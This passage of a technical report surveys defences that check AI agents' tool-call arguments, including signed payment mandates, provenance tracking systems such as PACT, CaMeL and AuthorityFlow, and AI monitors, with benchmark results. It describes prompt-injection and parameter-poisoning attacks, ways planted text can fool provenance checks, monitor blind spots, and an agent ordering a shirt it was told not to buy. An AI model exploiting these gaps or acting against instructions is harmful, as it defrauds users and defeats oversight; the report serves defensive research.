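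AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that an ordinary Cedar rule in this product can read only the call's own arguments, so it can't enforce the order-total limit. A developer can enforce the limit with custom code that runs before each call, a feature described in AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). AWS has also added "temporal" rules, which can refer to earlier calls in the same session. One example rule permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. This would stop an agent from looking up one account and then transferring to an invented one, but not from choosing the wrong one of two accounts it had looked up in that hour.

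### Signed spending limits

A shop that receives an agent's order can't see the rules that the agent's operator has set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to an industry standards body called the FIDO Alliance, puts the limits into a signed document that travels with the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how this works when the user is away at the time of purchase:

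1. The agent drafts the limits as an "open mandate".
2. The user reads and signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent puts together a basket, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs a "closed mandate" for that basket. It contains a hash, a short code calculated from the basket's contents, so any later change to the basket will show.
5. The merchant compares the basket with the limits on goods, and the provider of the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the limits on spending. Both must use deterministic code for this, meaning ordinary software that gives the same answer every time.

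AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on merchants, items and quantities, payment amount, total budget and payment date. In its sample, the user permits one model of shoe from one merchant for up to $200, and the agent pays $199. Limits this specific would catch most wrong values. The budget limit requires a running total of all payments under the mandate. Bank transfers are planned but not yet supported, so the protocol fits online shopping better than the invoice case.

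The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 in an example. Software should reject that value because it isn't a whole number, but could read it as a limit of about one dollar if it ignores the type.

Signed records can show what the user agreed to. An earlier version of AP2 distinguished two kinds of wrong purchase. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, the signed basket shows that the user accepted the wrong item. If the agent buys something that breaks the signed limits, the records are meant to reveal the mismatch. A wrong purchase is harder to settle if the agent drafts limits that are too wide, the user signs them without noticing, and the purchase falls inside them. The records are then consistent, although the user never wanted the item. The current version of AP2 does not cover how to handle disputes.

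In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all hold accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. Under AP2, the merchant should refuse the order if no signed mandate covers it. But the order could go through if the user signed a mandate for shirts the week before and it's still valid, because the instruction not to buy exists only in the conversation with the agent. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which makes this less likely.

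### Measured results

The published tests of such checks measure different things. Shi and colleagues ran Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) tests a firewall that inspects calls before they run. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three guardrails on an agent doing simulated office tasks such as customer service and finance.

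| Check | Test set | Effect on harm or failure | Effect on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | little change in tasks completed |
| Progent | ASB | attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | little change in tasks completed |
| AEGIS | 48 attacks, 500 sound calls | blocked all 48 | flagged 6 (1.2%) |
| Guardian Agent Bench guardrails | 151 failed and 429 successful runs | corrected 30 failures (19.9%) | blocked 2 successful runs (0.5%) |

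Progent's results are the best evidence here that restricting arguments as well as tools works better than restricting tools alone. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a defence that removes unneeded tools but ignores arguments let through more attacks than Progent did and prevented more useful work. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate didn't depend on human judgement, because the test automatically approved every expansion of the policy. Without updates, the first policy brought the rate down to 2.5%, and having a person review the policies brought it to zero.

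The agent in those tests ran on GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. The improvement in percentage points will be even smaller for current models that resist most injections without Progent. Few of the attacks tested are likely to resemble a false account number on a genuine bill, so the results can't be applied to the invoice case.

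AEGIS extracts all the text from a call's arguments, searches it for 22 known attack patterns and then applies any policy rules the owner has written. It adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 48 attacks from published lists and earlier benchmarks, which used database commands, shell commands, file paths and similar techniques. AEGIS blocked all 48, which shows that the patterns work on known techniques. But a refund of €845.00 contains no suspicious text, so it would pass unless the owner had added a rule about refunds. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "OR" condition, which one of the patterns treats as a sign of attack.

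Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decision in each of the guardrails that Naik and colleagues call "rule-based", so the results mostly measure an AI monitor. The same model also helped to write the scenarios and judged the outcomes. Only one of the three guardrails checks arguments, and the other two check for missing and unnecessary calls. The results are for all three together. The test used Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, on a framework called LlamaIndex. For that combination, invalid or missing arguments accounted for 15.4% of failures and missing tool calls for 45.8%. If those shares held for the 151 failed runs, about 23 involved arguments, and even a perfect argument check would have left most of the failures in place.

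### The cost of rules

Writing rules takes time, and strict rules can block actions the owner wants. The order-total rule, for example, would stop a shop from refunding an €84.50 order plus €6.90 for return postage. These are reasons to start with the few arguments that ranked highest in step 1, but not to leave an argument unlimited when a wrong value could do serious harm.

Software can help write the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a feature that turns plain English into candidate rules, then uses automated reasoning to check whether they are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends this to whole policy documents, including limits on how often an agent may act. These checks can find a rule that permits everything, but they can't determine whether the owner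 meant €500 or €5,000, so someone should still test each rule with values just below, exactly on and just above the limit. Three such test refunds would have revealed the mistake in AWS's $500 example.

A trial run shows how much useful work a rule would block. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it. A shop could run the order-total rule this way for a month, find the postage refunds among the flagged calls, and raise the limit to the order total plus postage. Even a low false alarm rate may matter at scale, since a rule with a 1.2% rate would block 12 valid refunds a day at a shop that handles 1,000 of them.

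The drawbacks of a rule also depend on what happens after it stops a call. Sending the call to a person lets valid refunds go through but takes up staff time. Returning an error to the agent takes less staff time, and the agent will correct many honest mistakes on its second attempt. But if the error message gives the limit as €84.50, the agent may simply enter €84.50, which passes every rule in the refund table even if the customer returned only the €12 item. A message that tells the agent to look up the returned items again is safer than one that reveals the limit.

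Limiting argument values is hardest to justify for tools that accept almost anything, such as a shell. There are too many legitimate commands to list, and a list short enough to be safe would make the agent much less useful. It is usually more practical to strictly limit what a command can reach, such as to a single project folder, than to write a rule for each value.

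## Tracing where each value came from

Two payments can look alike and differ only in where the account number came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the first run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice. The user has paid that supplier before, so the lookup returns the supplier's account number, and the agent sends the money there. In the second run, the inbox holds an attacker's message about a "March difference", and the agent pays an account number that appears only in that message. A checker can't tell the two payments apart from the final call alone. It also needs each value's provenance, which is the record of which source the value came from and how the agent derived it.

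Both runs come from AgentDojo, a simulated environment that most of the tests below use or extend. Its four settings are banking, Slack, travel and office work. A test gives the agent an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill, and may hide an attacker's task in something the agent reads. AgentDojo then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

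### Why a rule for the whole call fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the e-mail, but it should not affect who receives it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to prove that one simple kind of check can't work. The proof compares two calls to the same e-mail tool.

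| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | user | web page | allow |
| Attack | web page | web page | block |

Both calls contain outside text, so a check that looks only at whether anything in a call came from outside gives them the same decision. It either blocks the legitimate call along with the attack or allows both. A check with different requirements for the recipient and the body decides both correctly.

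The proof applies only to checks that reduce a call to that single fact. A list of permitted recipients, for example, could distinguish the two calls without any information about the values' origins.

### The PACT check

Fan and colleagues built a monitor called PACT that checks each argument separately. It works in four steps:

1. **Label each value.** A value gets one of four trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are "trusted" (constants set by the surrounding software), "user" (the user's own instructions), "tool output" (structured results from internal tools) and "external" (web pages, e-mails, retrieved files and outside services). PACT also keeps a list of the value's sources.
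2. **Merge the labels.** When the agent combines values, the result takes the lowest trust level among them and keeps all their sources.
3. **Look up the requirement.** Each argument has a role, such as target or content, and the role sets a minimum trust level. By default, a target such as a recipient or an account needs at least "user", a password needs "trusted", and content may be "external". A developer can also forbid particular sources for an argument.
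4. **Compare.** The call runs only if every argument meets its requirement.

In the attack on the e-mail tool, the comparison looks like this:

```
trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

recipient   needs: user       has: external   fail
body        needs: external   has: external   pass
result: block
```

The list of sources matters when a value passes through several tools. If an internal tool reformats a web page, the result may be labeled "tool output", but the web page stays on the list, so a rule that forbids web pages still applies. When Fan and colleagues stopped carrying the sources forward in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

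In the invoice case, the default requirement blocks the correct payment as well as the fraudulent one. The owner says "pay Northfield Paper's March invoice" and never mentions an account number. A number taken from the invoice is "external", and one taken from the company's supplier file is "tool output". Both rank below "user". In PACT's most detailed setting, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that lets a value pass one failed condition, for named roles only, without erasing its sources. A company could use a check against the supplier file as that procedure, but the safety of the payment would then depend on the file.

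PACT also has no role for quantities, so the developer would have to decide which sources may set an amount.

### How CaMeL keeps instructions and data apart

Much of the research on provenance compares its results with CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains how CaMeL works. The design uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads e-mails, web pages and other outside material and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the arguments with their tags and allows or denies the call.

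An instruction hidden in an e-mail therefore never reaches the planning model. It can still change an extracted value, such as an account number, but the value keeps its tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, works through an example where a recipient's address comes from an untrusted e-mail and is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the call.

Fan and colleagues group CaMeL with the checks that judge a call as a whole. That seems too harsh, because a CaMeL policy receives each argument's own tags and could apply a stricter rule to the recipient than to the body. Ameur and colleagues describe CaMeL as working on individual values. The proof above therefore doesn't show that CaMeL must block sound e-mails.

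In practice, CaMeL blocks a lot of legitimate work. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, but later tests with other models found much lower rates. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) found that CaMeL solved 31.0% of tasks from AgentDojo and a newer collection, AgentDyn, and they attribute the loss to its strict isolation. CaMeL also blocked 99.3% of attacks there, the highest share in their comparison.

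### How well PACT works

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct origins and roles. PACT allowed all nine sound calls and blocked all eight attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack, but it blocked six of the sound calls as well. Because each scenario contained the conflict that PACT is meant to resolve, this result mostly confirms the logic of the design.

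A harder test used 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks from AgentDojo, and here software had to infer the roles and origins.

| Agent model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, CaMeL | Benign utility, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

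With the last three models, PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL, and both systems blocked every attack. For the other two, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper's results table gives PACT a security score of 100%, but its text gives 96.3%, a difference of one attack out of 27.

The security scores are weak evidence because, without a defence, only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded against each model. A perfect score therefore meant stopping at most three attacks. The utility figures are more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT prevented the agent from completing 13 of the 58 tasks it could otherwise complete, and CaMeL prevented it from completing 28.

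That drawback may come partly from how AgentDojo words its tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal point out that its users don't state the sensitive values, so the agent has to find them in outside material, as when a user asks it to read `payments.txt` and pay the bill. They argue that real users would often give the account number themselves, which makes an origin check much easier. That may be true of a person paying a friend, but a company that pays hundreds of invoices is closer to AgentDojo's tasks.

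### Working out the origin

PACT depends on identifying where each value came from, which is hard after a language model has read, summarised and rewritten the material. The automatic version first searches for an exact match in the user's request and earlier tool results. It then looks for recognisable transformations of known values, and uses a language model for the rest. If the origin of an authority-bearing argument is unclear, PACT gives it a low trust level.

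On 20 real MCP tools, this process assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. In the AgentDojo runs, wrong roles caused sound tool calls to be blocked, while wrong origins mainly affected tasks that put text from a web page into an e-mail. The most serious remaining error was labeling a tool's output as more trustworthy than it was, because later checks rely on that label.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. When Fan and colleagues randomly mislabelled half of all roles, PACT with its additional safety rules still blocked 88.0% of attacks. When they labelled every target as content, it blocked only 40.0%. Developers should therefore check the roles of recipients, accounts and paths by hand, at least for tools that can do serious damage. Ameur and colleagues had a similar problem with their own software for inferring roles, which missed 25.9% of authority-bearing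 arguments in a set from six outside connectors.

Checking by hand doesn't have to take long. In a seven-day trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. With so few calls, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 1%.

Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry requires the agent to name the source of each argument and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Developers can add this without changing the agent's tools, but a misled agent may report the wrong source. Agent-Sentry therefore compares the reports with the raw text. For example, it treats an account number as a warning sign if the agent attributes it to the user but it appears in an e-mail. CaMeL avoids this weakness because its interpreter attaches the origin tags, but developers must build the agent around that interpreter.

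### Whether a source may decide a value

A single trust level for each source can be too coarse. A bank's list of transactions is a reliable record of accounts and amounts, but the person who sends a payment writes its subject line. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks the agent to pay the extra amount for Spotify in March after a price rise. The subject line of one transaction contains a different account and an instruction to update a scheduled payment. An AI model meant to guard against unsafe calls allowed the new recipient.

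In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack parameter poisoning, because the agent takes the action the user wanted but with a value the attacker chose. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, makes trust depend on the task and the field. It first splits each tool result into parts, separating, for example, a field maintained by the bank from text written by a customer. A language model then uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to decide which part may establish which fact. AuthorityFlow fixes those decisions before it examines the values the agent chose, so planted text can't influence the decisions afterwards.

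When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow lists the facts behind each argument and finds the evidence for them. It then applies two tests. The first is whether the evidence supports the fact, and the second is whether its source may decide that fact for this task. Every important argument has to pass both. Applied to the invoice case, the tests would ideally give these results:

| Value in the call | Evidence | Supports the value? | May decide it? |
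|---|---|---|---|
| the supplier's account | supplier file | yes | yes |
| a stranger's account | text of an e-mail | yes | no |
| €4,810 | invoice for €4,180 | no | yes |

The third row involves no attacker. A check on sources alone could accept €4,810 if the agent named the invoice as its source, but the first test compares the amount with what the invoice contains. However, Wang and colleagues measured only attacks, so their results don't show how often AuthorityFlow would catch such mistakes.

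### Results on altered values

To test AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, an extension of AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but one also contains false information from an attacker. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that the agent executes.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Benign utility, GPT-4o |
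|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 57.64% | 81.94% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 91.67% | 52.08% | 83.33% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 59.72% | 84.72% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 43.06% | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 86.11% | 46.53% | 76.39% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 70.83% | 67.36% | 81.94% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% | 37.50% | 79.86% |
| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 2.08% | 39.58% |
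| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 5.56% | 73.61% |

The six defences between "None" and CaMeL mainly target injected instructions or the unexpected calls they cause. Sandwiching and Spotlighting change how the prompt presents outside text. MELON runs the task again with the user's request hidden and compares the calls, and AttriGuard uses replays to check whether outside text caused a call. IPIGuard plans which calls may happen and rejects the rest. None of these five brought attack success below 43% with either model. DRIFT did somewhat better, perhaps because it plans constraints on the arguments as well as the sequence of calls.

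FactAuthBench didn't include any of the leading models of late 2026. The low attack success rates in OpenAI's own tests don't show how those models would do on the benchmark, because OpenAI's definition of an attack leaves out false values of this kind.

With Qwen3.6-27B, CaMeL let through one attack and AuthorityFlow let through 13. But CaMeL completed only 63 of the 144 ordinary tasks, while AuthorityFlow completed 119. The better choice depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack and these rates held, a company that chose CaMeL would have about 4,700 more unfinished tasks for each additional attack it stopped. That might be acceptable for large transfers that staff can complete by hand, but it would hardly be acceptable for small refunds.

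Wang and colleagues also removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time, using Qwen3.6-27B as the agent.

| Version of AuthorityFlow | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.03% | 82.64% |
| Without the test of whether the source may decide | 62.50% | 86.81% |
| Without the test of whether the evidence supports the value | 28.47% | 84.03% |
| Without tracing the facts behind a value | 11.81% | 56.94% |
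| With fixed trust instead of trust for the task | 7.64% | 59.72% |

Both tests help greatly to stop attacks, and the source test helps more. Judging sources by the task hardly affects security, but it preserves about a quarter of the sound work that the agent would otherwise complete. The results also depend on which language model applies the tests. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B, attack success rose to 24.31% and benign utility fell to 62.50%.

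Blocking a false value doesn't complete the user's task. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed 27.08% of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues added a step that proposed a corrected value and checked it again, completion rose to 58.33% with no increase in attack success. With GPT-4o, the added step raised completion from 20.83% to 60.42%.

### Requiring a known payee

A much simpler check accepts a payment only if the account already appears in the user's records. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, without running the agent again. They compared it with a rule that flags every payment made without prior approval. Since AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, that rule flags all the payments it recognises.

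| Rule for banking runs | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The catch rate here is the share of successful attacks in which the rule flagged a call. The number of runs with false alarms fell from 11 to 6, but only 25 runs had no attack, so the 24.0% rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11.5% and 43.4%. The improvement is more certain, because the known-payee rule flags only payments that the broader rule also flags and so can't add false alarms. In 700 attack-free banking runs from many models, it removed 75.

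A similar rule for e-mail required the recipient to appear in a directory or calendar entry. It had a smaller effect, reducing false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and the catch rate from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The records need protection because an attacker who can write text that the agent reads may be able to make a new account look familiar. In 94% of the flagged banking runs, one planted line was enough to make a naive version of the check accept the attacker's account. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the account appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had issued. This stopped the planted lines from working and changed neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate. The two versions give the same results on runs without planted lines, so a developer has to attack the check to find out which one is in use.

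The stricter version resembles the AWS rule that permits transfers only to accounts that a recent lookup returned. It offers no protection if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

### Combining origins with other evidence

Two newer systems combine provenance with other information. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. One traces paths from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect. The other compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request, including limits on resources, arguments and budget. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the two checks together with newer agent models. The table gives their AgentDojo results, with the attack success rate for the most successful group of attacks.

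| Agent model | Attack success: none / CaMeL / PACE | Task score: none / CaMeL / PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 0.3% / 0.0% | 62.6% / 35.1% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 28.1% / 5.1% | 75.7% / 60.0% / 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 36.1% / 8.1% | 73.8% / 57.0% / 72.1% |

The 100% for GPT-5.6 Luna is far higher than the 2.94% in OpenAI's own injection test, partly because Li and colleagues report only the most successful group of attacks. CaMeL also did much worse at stopping attacks here than in the other comparisons, which suggests its score depends heavily on the setup and policies.

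Li and colleagues' component tests, on a smaller set of cases with the Qwen model, suggest that tracing paths alone blocks too many legitimate actions. The path check and the check against the user's request each reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to zero when used alone. But the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks with the path check, compared with 64.6% with the request check and 76.8% with no defence. The complete system reached 67.2%, partly because it restores calls that the path check blocked if the request check approves them. The proof that PACE cuts off all recorded harmful paths therefore applies to a stricter version that Li and colleagues didn't test.

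Agent-Sentry learns from past runs instead. A classifier first examines the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments. If the result is inconclusive, a second check accepts values that appeared in earlier sound runs and come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining calls, which made up 3.1% of decisions in the main test. In that test, which used runs Sequeira and Iqbal generated themselves, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the sound runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks.

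In the headline result, the rule-based version of the system allowed 95.1% of sound runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, but Sequeira and Iqbal fitted and tested it on the same runs. On runs held back from fitting, that version allowed 87.1% and blocked 93.2%, while the version with a trained classifier allowed 69.1% and blocked 91.2%. These held-out figures are a better guide to performance on new tasks. PACE doesn't depend on past runs in this way, but someone has to describe each tool's effects for it.

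Invoices are difficult for Agent-Sentry too. Its language model checks for commands in places that should contain only information, such as a line in a bill that tells the agent to use another account. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice that simply contains the attacker's account number.

### Wrong values from trusted sources

A provenance check can't detect an error in a trusted source. If someone has changed the supplier's account in the company's own file, the agent's payment will still trace back to that trusted file. Text from outside that gets into a trusted document causes the same problem. Ameur and colleagues tested 40 such attacks, and a check that used only provenance let all 40 through because it treated the documents as trusted.

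The agent can also choose the wrong value from a correct source, such as the legal team's address instead of the manager's from the company directory. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 wrong values from trusted internal material, and the provenance check accepted all of them. Comparing each value with the user's intent blocked 48. Their full system, which also checks the destinations of database queries against a registry, blocked all 50. The cases were synthetic, and the checker received a ready-made statement of the user's intent. PACT wasn't part of the test, but it has no rule for choosing between two addresses from the same directory with the same label.

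The Lobstar Wilde loss would have been hard to stop for the same reason, since the amount came from a real lookup of the agent's own wallet. A wallet balance isn't evidence of the size of a purchase, so AuthorityFlow's support test might have caught the mistake, but only if the system had identified the purchase as the relevant fact.

Checking whether a value is plausible can catch some of these errors. *ConfGuard* does this for agents that plan machine maintenance by comparing each value with a physical model of the machine. Developers can run it alongside a provenance check. A payment system could compare an amount with the supplier's earlier invoices, which would probably stop a payment of €41,800 to Northfield Paper, but perhaps not one of €4,810.

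Content fields are another gap, because they are meant to accept outside text, which may include a link to a fraudulent site. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee, so e-mail bodies still need their own limit on links. On Agent-SafetyBench, a broader collection of unsafe agent behaviour, PACT blocked 90.1% of cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation. It also let through only 39.3% of the sound cases.

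## Using an AI monitor to judge the call

Rules and origin checks need something exact to compare an argument with, such as a maximum, a supplier list or a record of where a value came from. An e-mail body has no list of permitted values, and nobody can list in advance every folder that "clear out the old files" might reasonably cover. For arguments like these, a developer can have a second AI system judge whether the call fits the owner's request. Researchers often call such a monitor a guardrail, especially if it can stop the call.

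### What the monitor receives and returns

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a monitor checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. The monitor receives the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the pending call and, if available, the tool descriptions. It then labels the pending call safe, controversial or unsafe. TS-Guard, the monitor that Mou and colleagues trained, also writes a short analysis and states whether the request is harmful and whether the pending call is linked to an attack in something the agent has read.

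In the invoice case, the input might look like this:

```json
{
  "request": "Pay Northfield Paper's March invoice.",
  "history": [
    {"call": "read_file('march_invoice.pdf')",
     "result": "Northfield Paper. Total due: EUR 4,180.00"}
  ],
  "pending_call": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {"recipient_name": "Northfield Paper",
                  "amount": 4810.00, "currency": "EUR"}
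  }
}
```

The monitor can notice the error here only because the history contains the invoice total.

| What the monitor sees besides the call | What it can conclude about €4,810 |
|---|---|
| nothing | this is a well-formed payment |
| the request | the supplier is right, and the amount may be |
| the request and the agent's note "invoice total €4,810" | the amount seems to be right |
| the request and the text of the invoice | the amount is €630 too high |

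The agent's note does more harm than good, because it presents the agent's misreading as evidence.

Some products deliberately leave out much of this material. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides on most actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a description on a personal website, the software removes the agent's own text and the results of its tools from the classifier's input. Neither hostile text in a file nor a misleading note from the agent can therefore steer the classifier directly. But this would also remove the invoice, so the classifier could recognise €4,810 as wrong only if the user had typed the correct amount.

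A developer could extract the invoice total with ordinary software and give the monitor only that number, but a simple rule can then compare the two amounts more reliably than a language model can.

### One call or the whole history

A monitor that reads only the pending call takes little compute, but it misses harm that depends on earlier steps. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* argues this about attacks in which each action looks legitimate on its own. The web link with a customer's leaked address is one example.

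Monitors don't seem to become less accurate when they read a long history. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy stayed roughly level as runs grew longer, and was higher in runs of at least 15 steps than in runs of five. They suggest that tool descriptions dominate a short input, while a longer one gives the monitor more of the agent's behaviour to judge.

Some monitors read the history only after the run has finished. They can help an investigator, but they can't stop the payment.

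### What to do with a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to end the task, but this also ends legitimate tasks that contain one suspicious item. Mou and colleagues compared this with sending TS-Guard's analysis back to the agent so that it could try something else. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 56.2% without a monitor and about 1% with either response. The agent completed 42.8% of the users' tasks when it received feedback, compared with 20.8% when a flag ended the task.

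The content of the feedback matters too. In another test, with a Qwen model as the agent, attack success fell to 7.0% when the agent received the full analysis, compared with 26.0% when it received only the safety label. As with a rule's error message, though, the feedback shouldn't reveal the exact limit.

A monitor can also pass uncertain calls to a person, but this requires a trustworthy measure of its confidence. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely guardrails' confidence matched their accuracy. For every public guardrail in the test, the two differed by an average of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Such a guardrail may approve a harmful call with near-total confidence, so nobody would review it.

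### Tests on altered arguments

The most detailed results on arguments come from TraceSafe-Bench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues. They started with agent runs that had completed their tasks correctly. In each run they altered one element, such as a value in the call, the tool's description or the user's request, and cut the run off at the affected call. They made 90 runs for each of 12 risk categories and tested 13 general models and seven specialised guardrails on them.

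Three of the categories concern ordinary argument values. A "made-up value" is one that the agent needed and supplied itself because the user's request didn't contain it. A "redundant argument" is a valid extra setting that nobody asked for. An "ambiguous argument" is one whose unit or format isn't specified in the tool's description, so the agent may assume euros when the tool expects dollars. The table gives results for five monitors that received definitions of the risks and answered "safe" or "unsafe".

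| Monitor | Made-up values caught | Redundant arguments caught | Ambiguous arguments caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.8% | 92.2% | 62.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8% | 98.9% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 3.7% |

All five monitors flagged runs with made-up values less often than sound runs, so a flag from any of them was no evidence that a value had been made up. One reason may be that the altered runs stop at the altered call, while the sound runs continue to the end and give the monitor more to flag.

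The first four monitors did much better when a value looked out of place, such as an access key in a call to a weather service, than when it looked ordinary, such as an invented file name. Each caught at least 97% of the runs in which the agent passed an access key or the user's personal data to a tool that had no use for it.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B flagged 90.4% of sound runs when asked for a yes-or-no answer, but only 16.0% when asked to choose between "benign" and four broad groups of risk. With the four groups, it put 93.3% of made-up values in the right group, but it identified only 20.0% of them when given 12 specific risks. GPT-5.4 mini identified only 18.9% of made-up values even with the four broad groups, so a developer can't count on this wording to help every model. Together, the monitors that chose among the specific risks labeled 67.6%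 of made-up values "benign".

These figures probably understate how well monitors would find harmful arguments, because many made-up values do no harm. In one example, a user asks for a new document without naming it, and the agent calls it `project_summary.txt`. GPT-5 mini judged the run safe, which the benchmark counts as a miss, although most owners would accept the name. But the same leniency would be dangerous if the agent had invented an account number.

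### Which skills predict a good monitor

Chen and colleagues found that the monitors' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with their results on a test of describing structured data accurately, and 0.63 with a coding test. The correlation was only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. They explain this by saying that a monitor has to parse nested fields and schemas before it can judge what a call would do. Scores also didn't rise steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family, between the 1.7B and 32B versions.

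The comparison covers at most 20 monitors, so the exact correlations are uncertain. It still suggests that a developer should choose a monitor by testing it on real tool calls rather than by its reputation for refusing harmful requests.

Pham and colleagues' results support the idea that format is a large part of the problem. They retrained a very small guardrail (0.6 billion parameters) on 1,000 safety cases that each appeared in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They tested it on ATBench, a collection of agent runs in a log format it hadn't seen. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose by 56.6 points, nearly matching GPT-5.2's. The score covers all kinds of unsafe behaviour, so the improvement on wrong arguments could be larger or smaller.

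### Specialised and general monitors

A specialised guardrail is usually smaller and faster than a general model, but its training may not have included tool calls. *Parallax* (2026) tested layered defences for agents. A small classifier trained on the text of prompt injections flagged 14 of 50 legitimate actions as injections, including ordinary file writes and e-mails, with a reported confidence of 1.00. When the system instead sent those types of action to a language model that considered the context, it blocked none of the 50. With only 50 actions tested, the system's real false alarm rate could still be several per cent.

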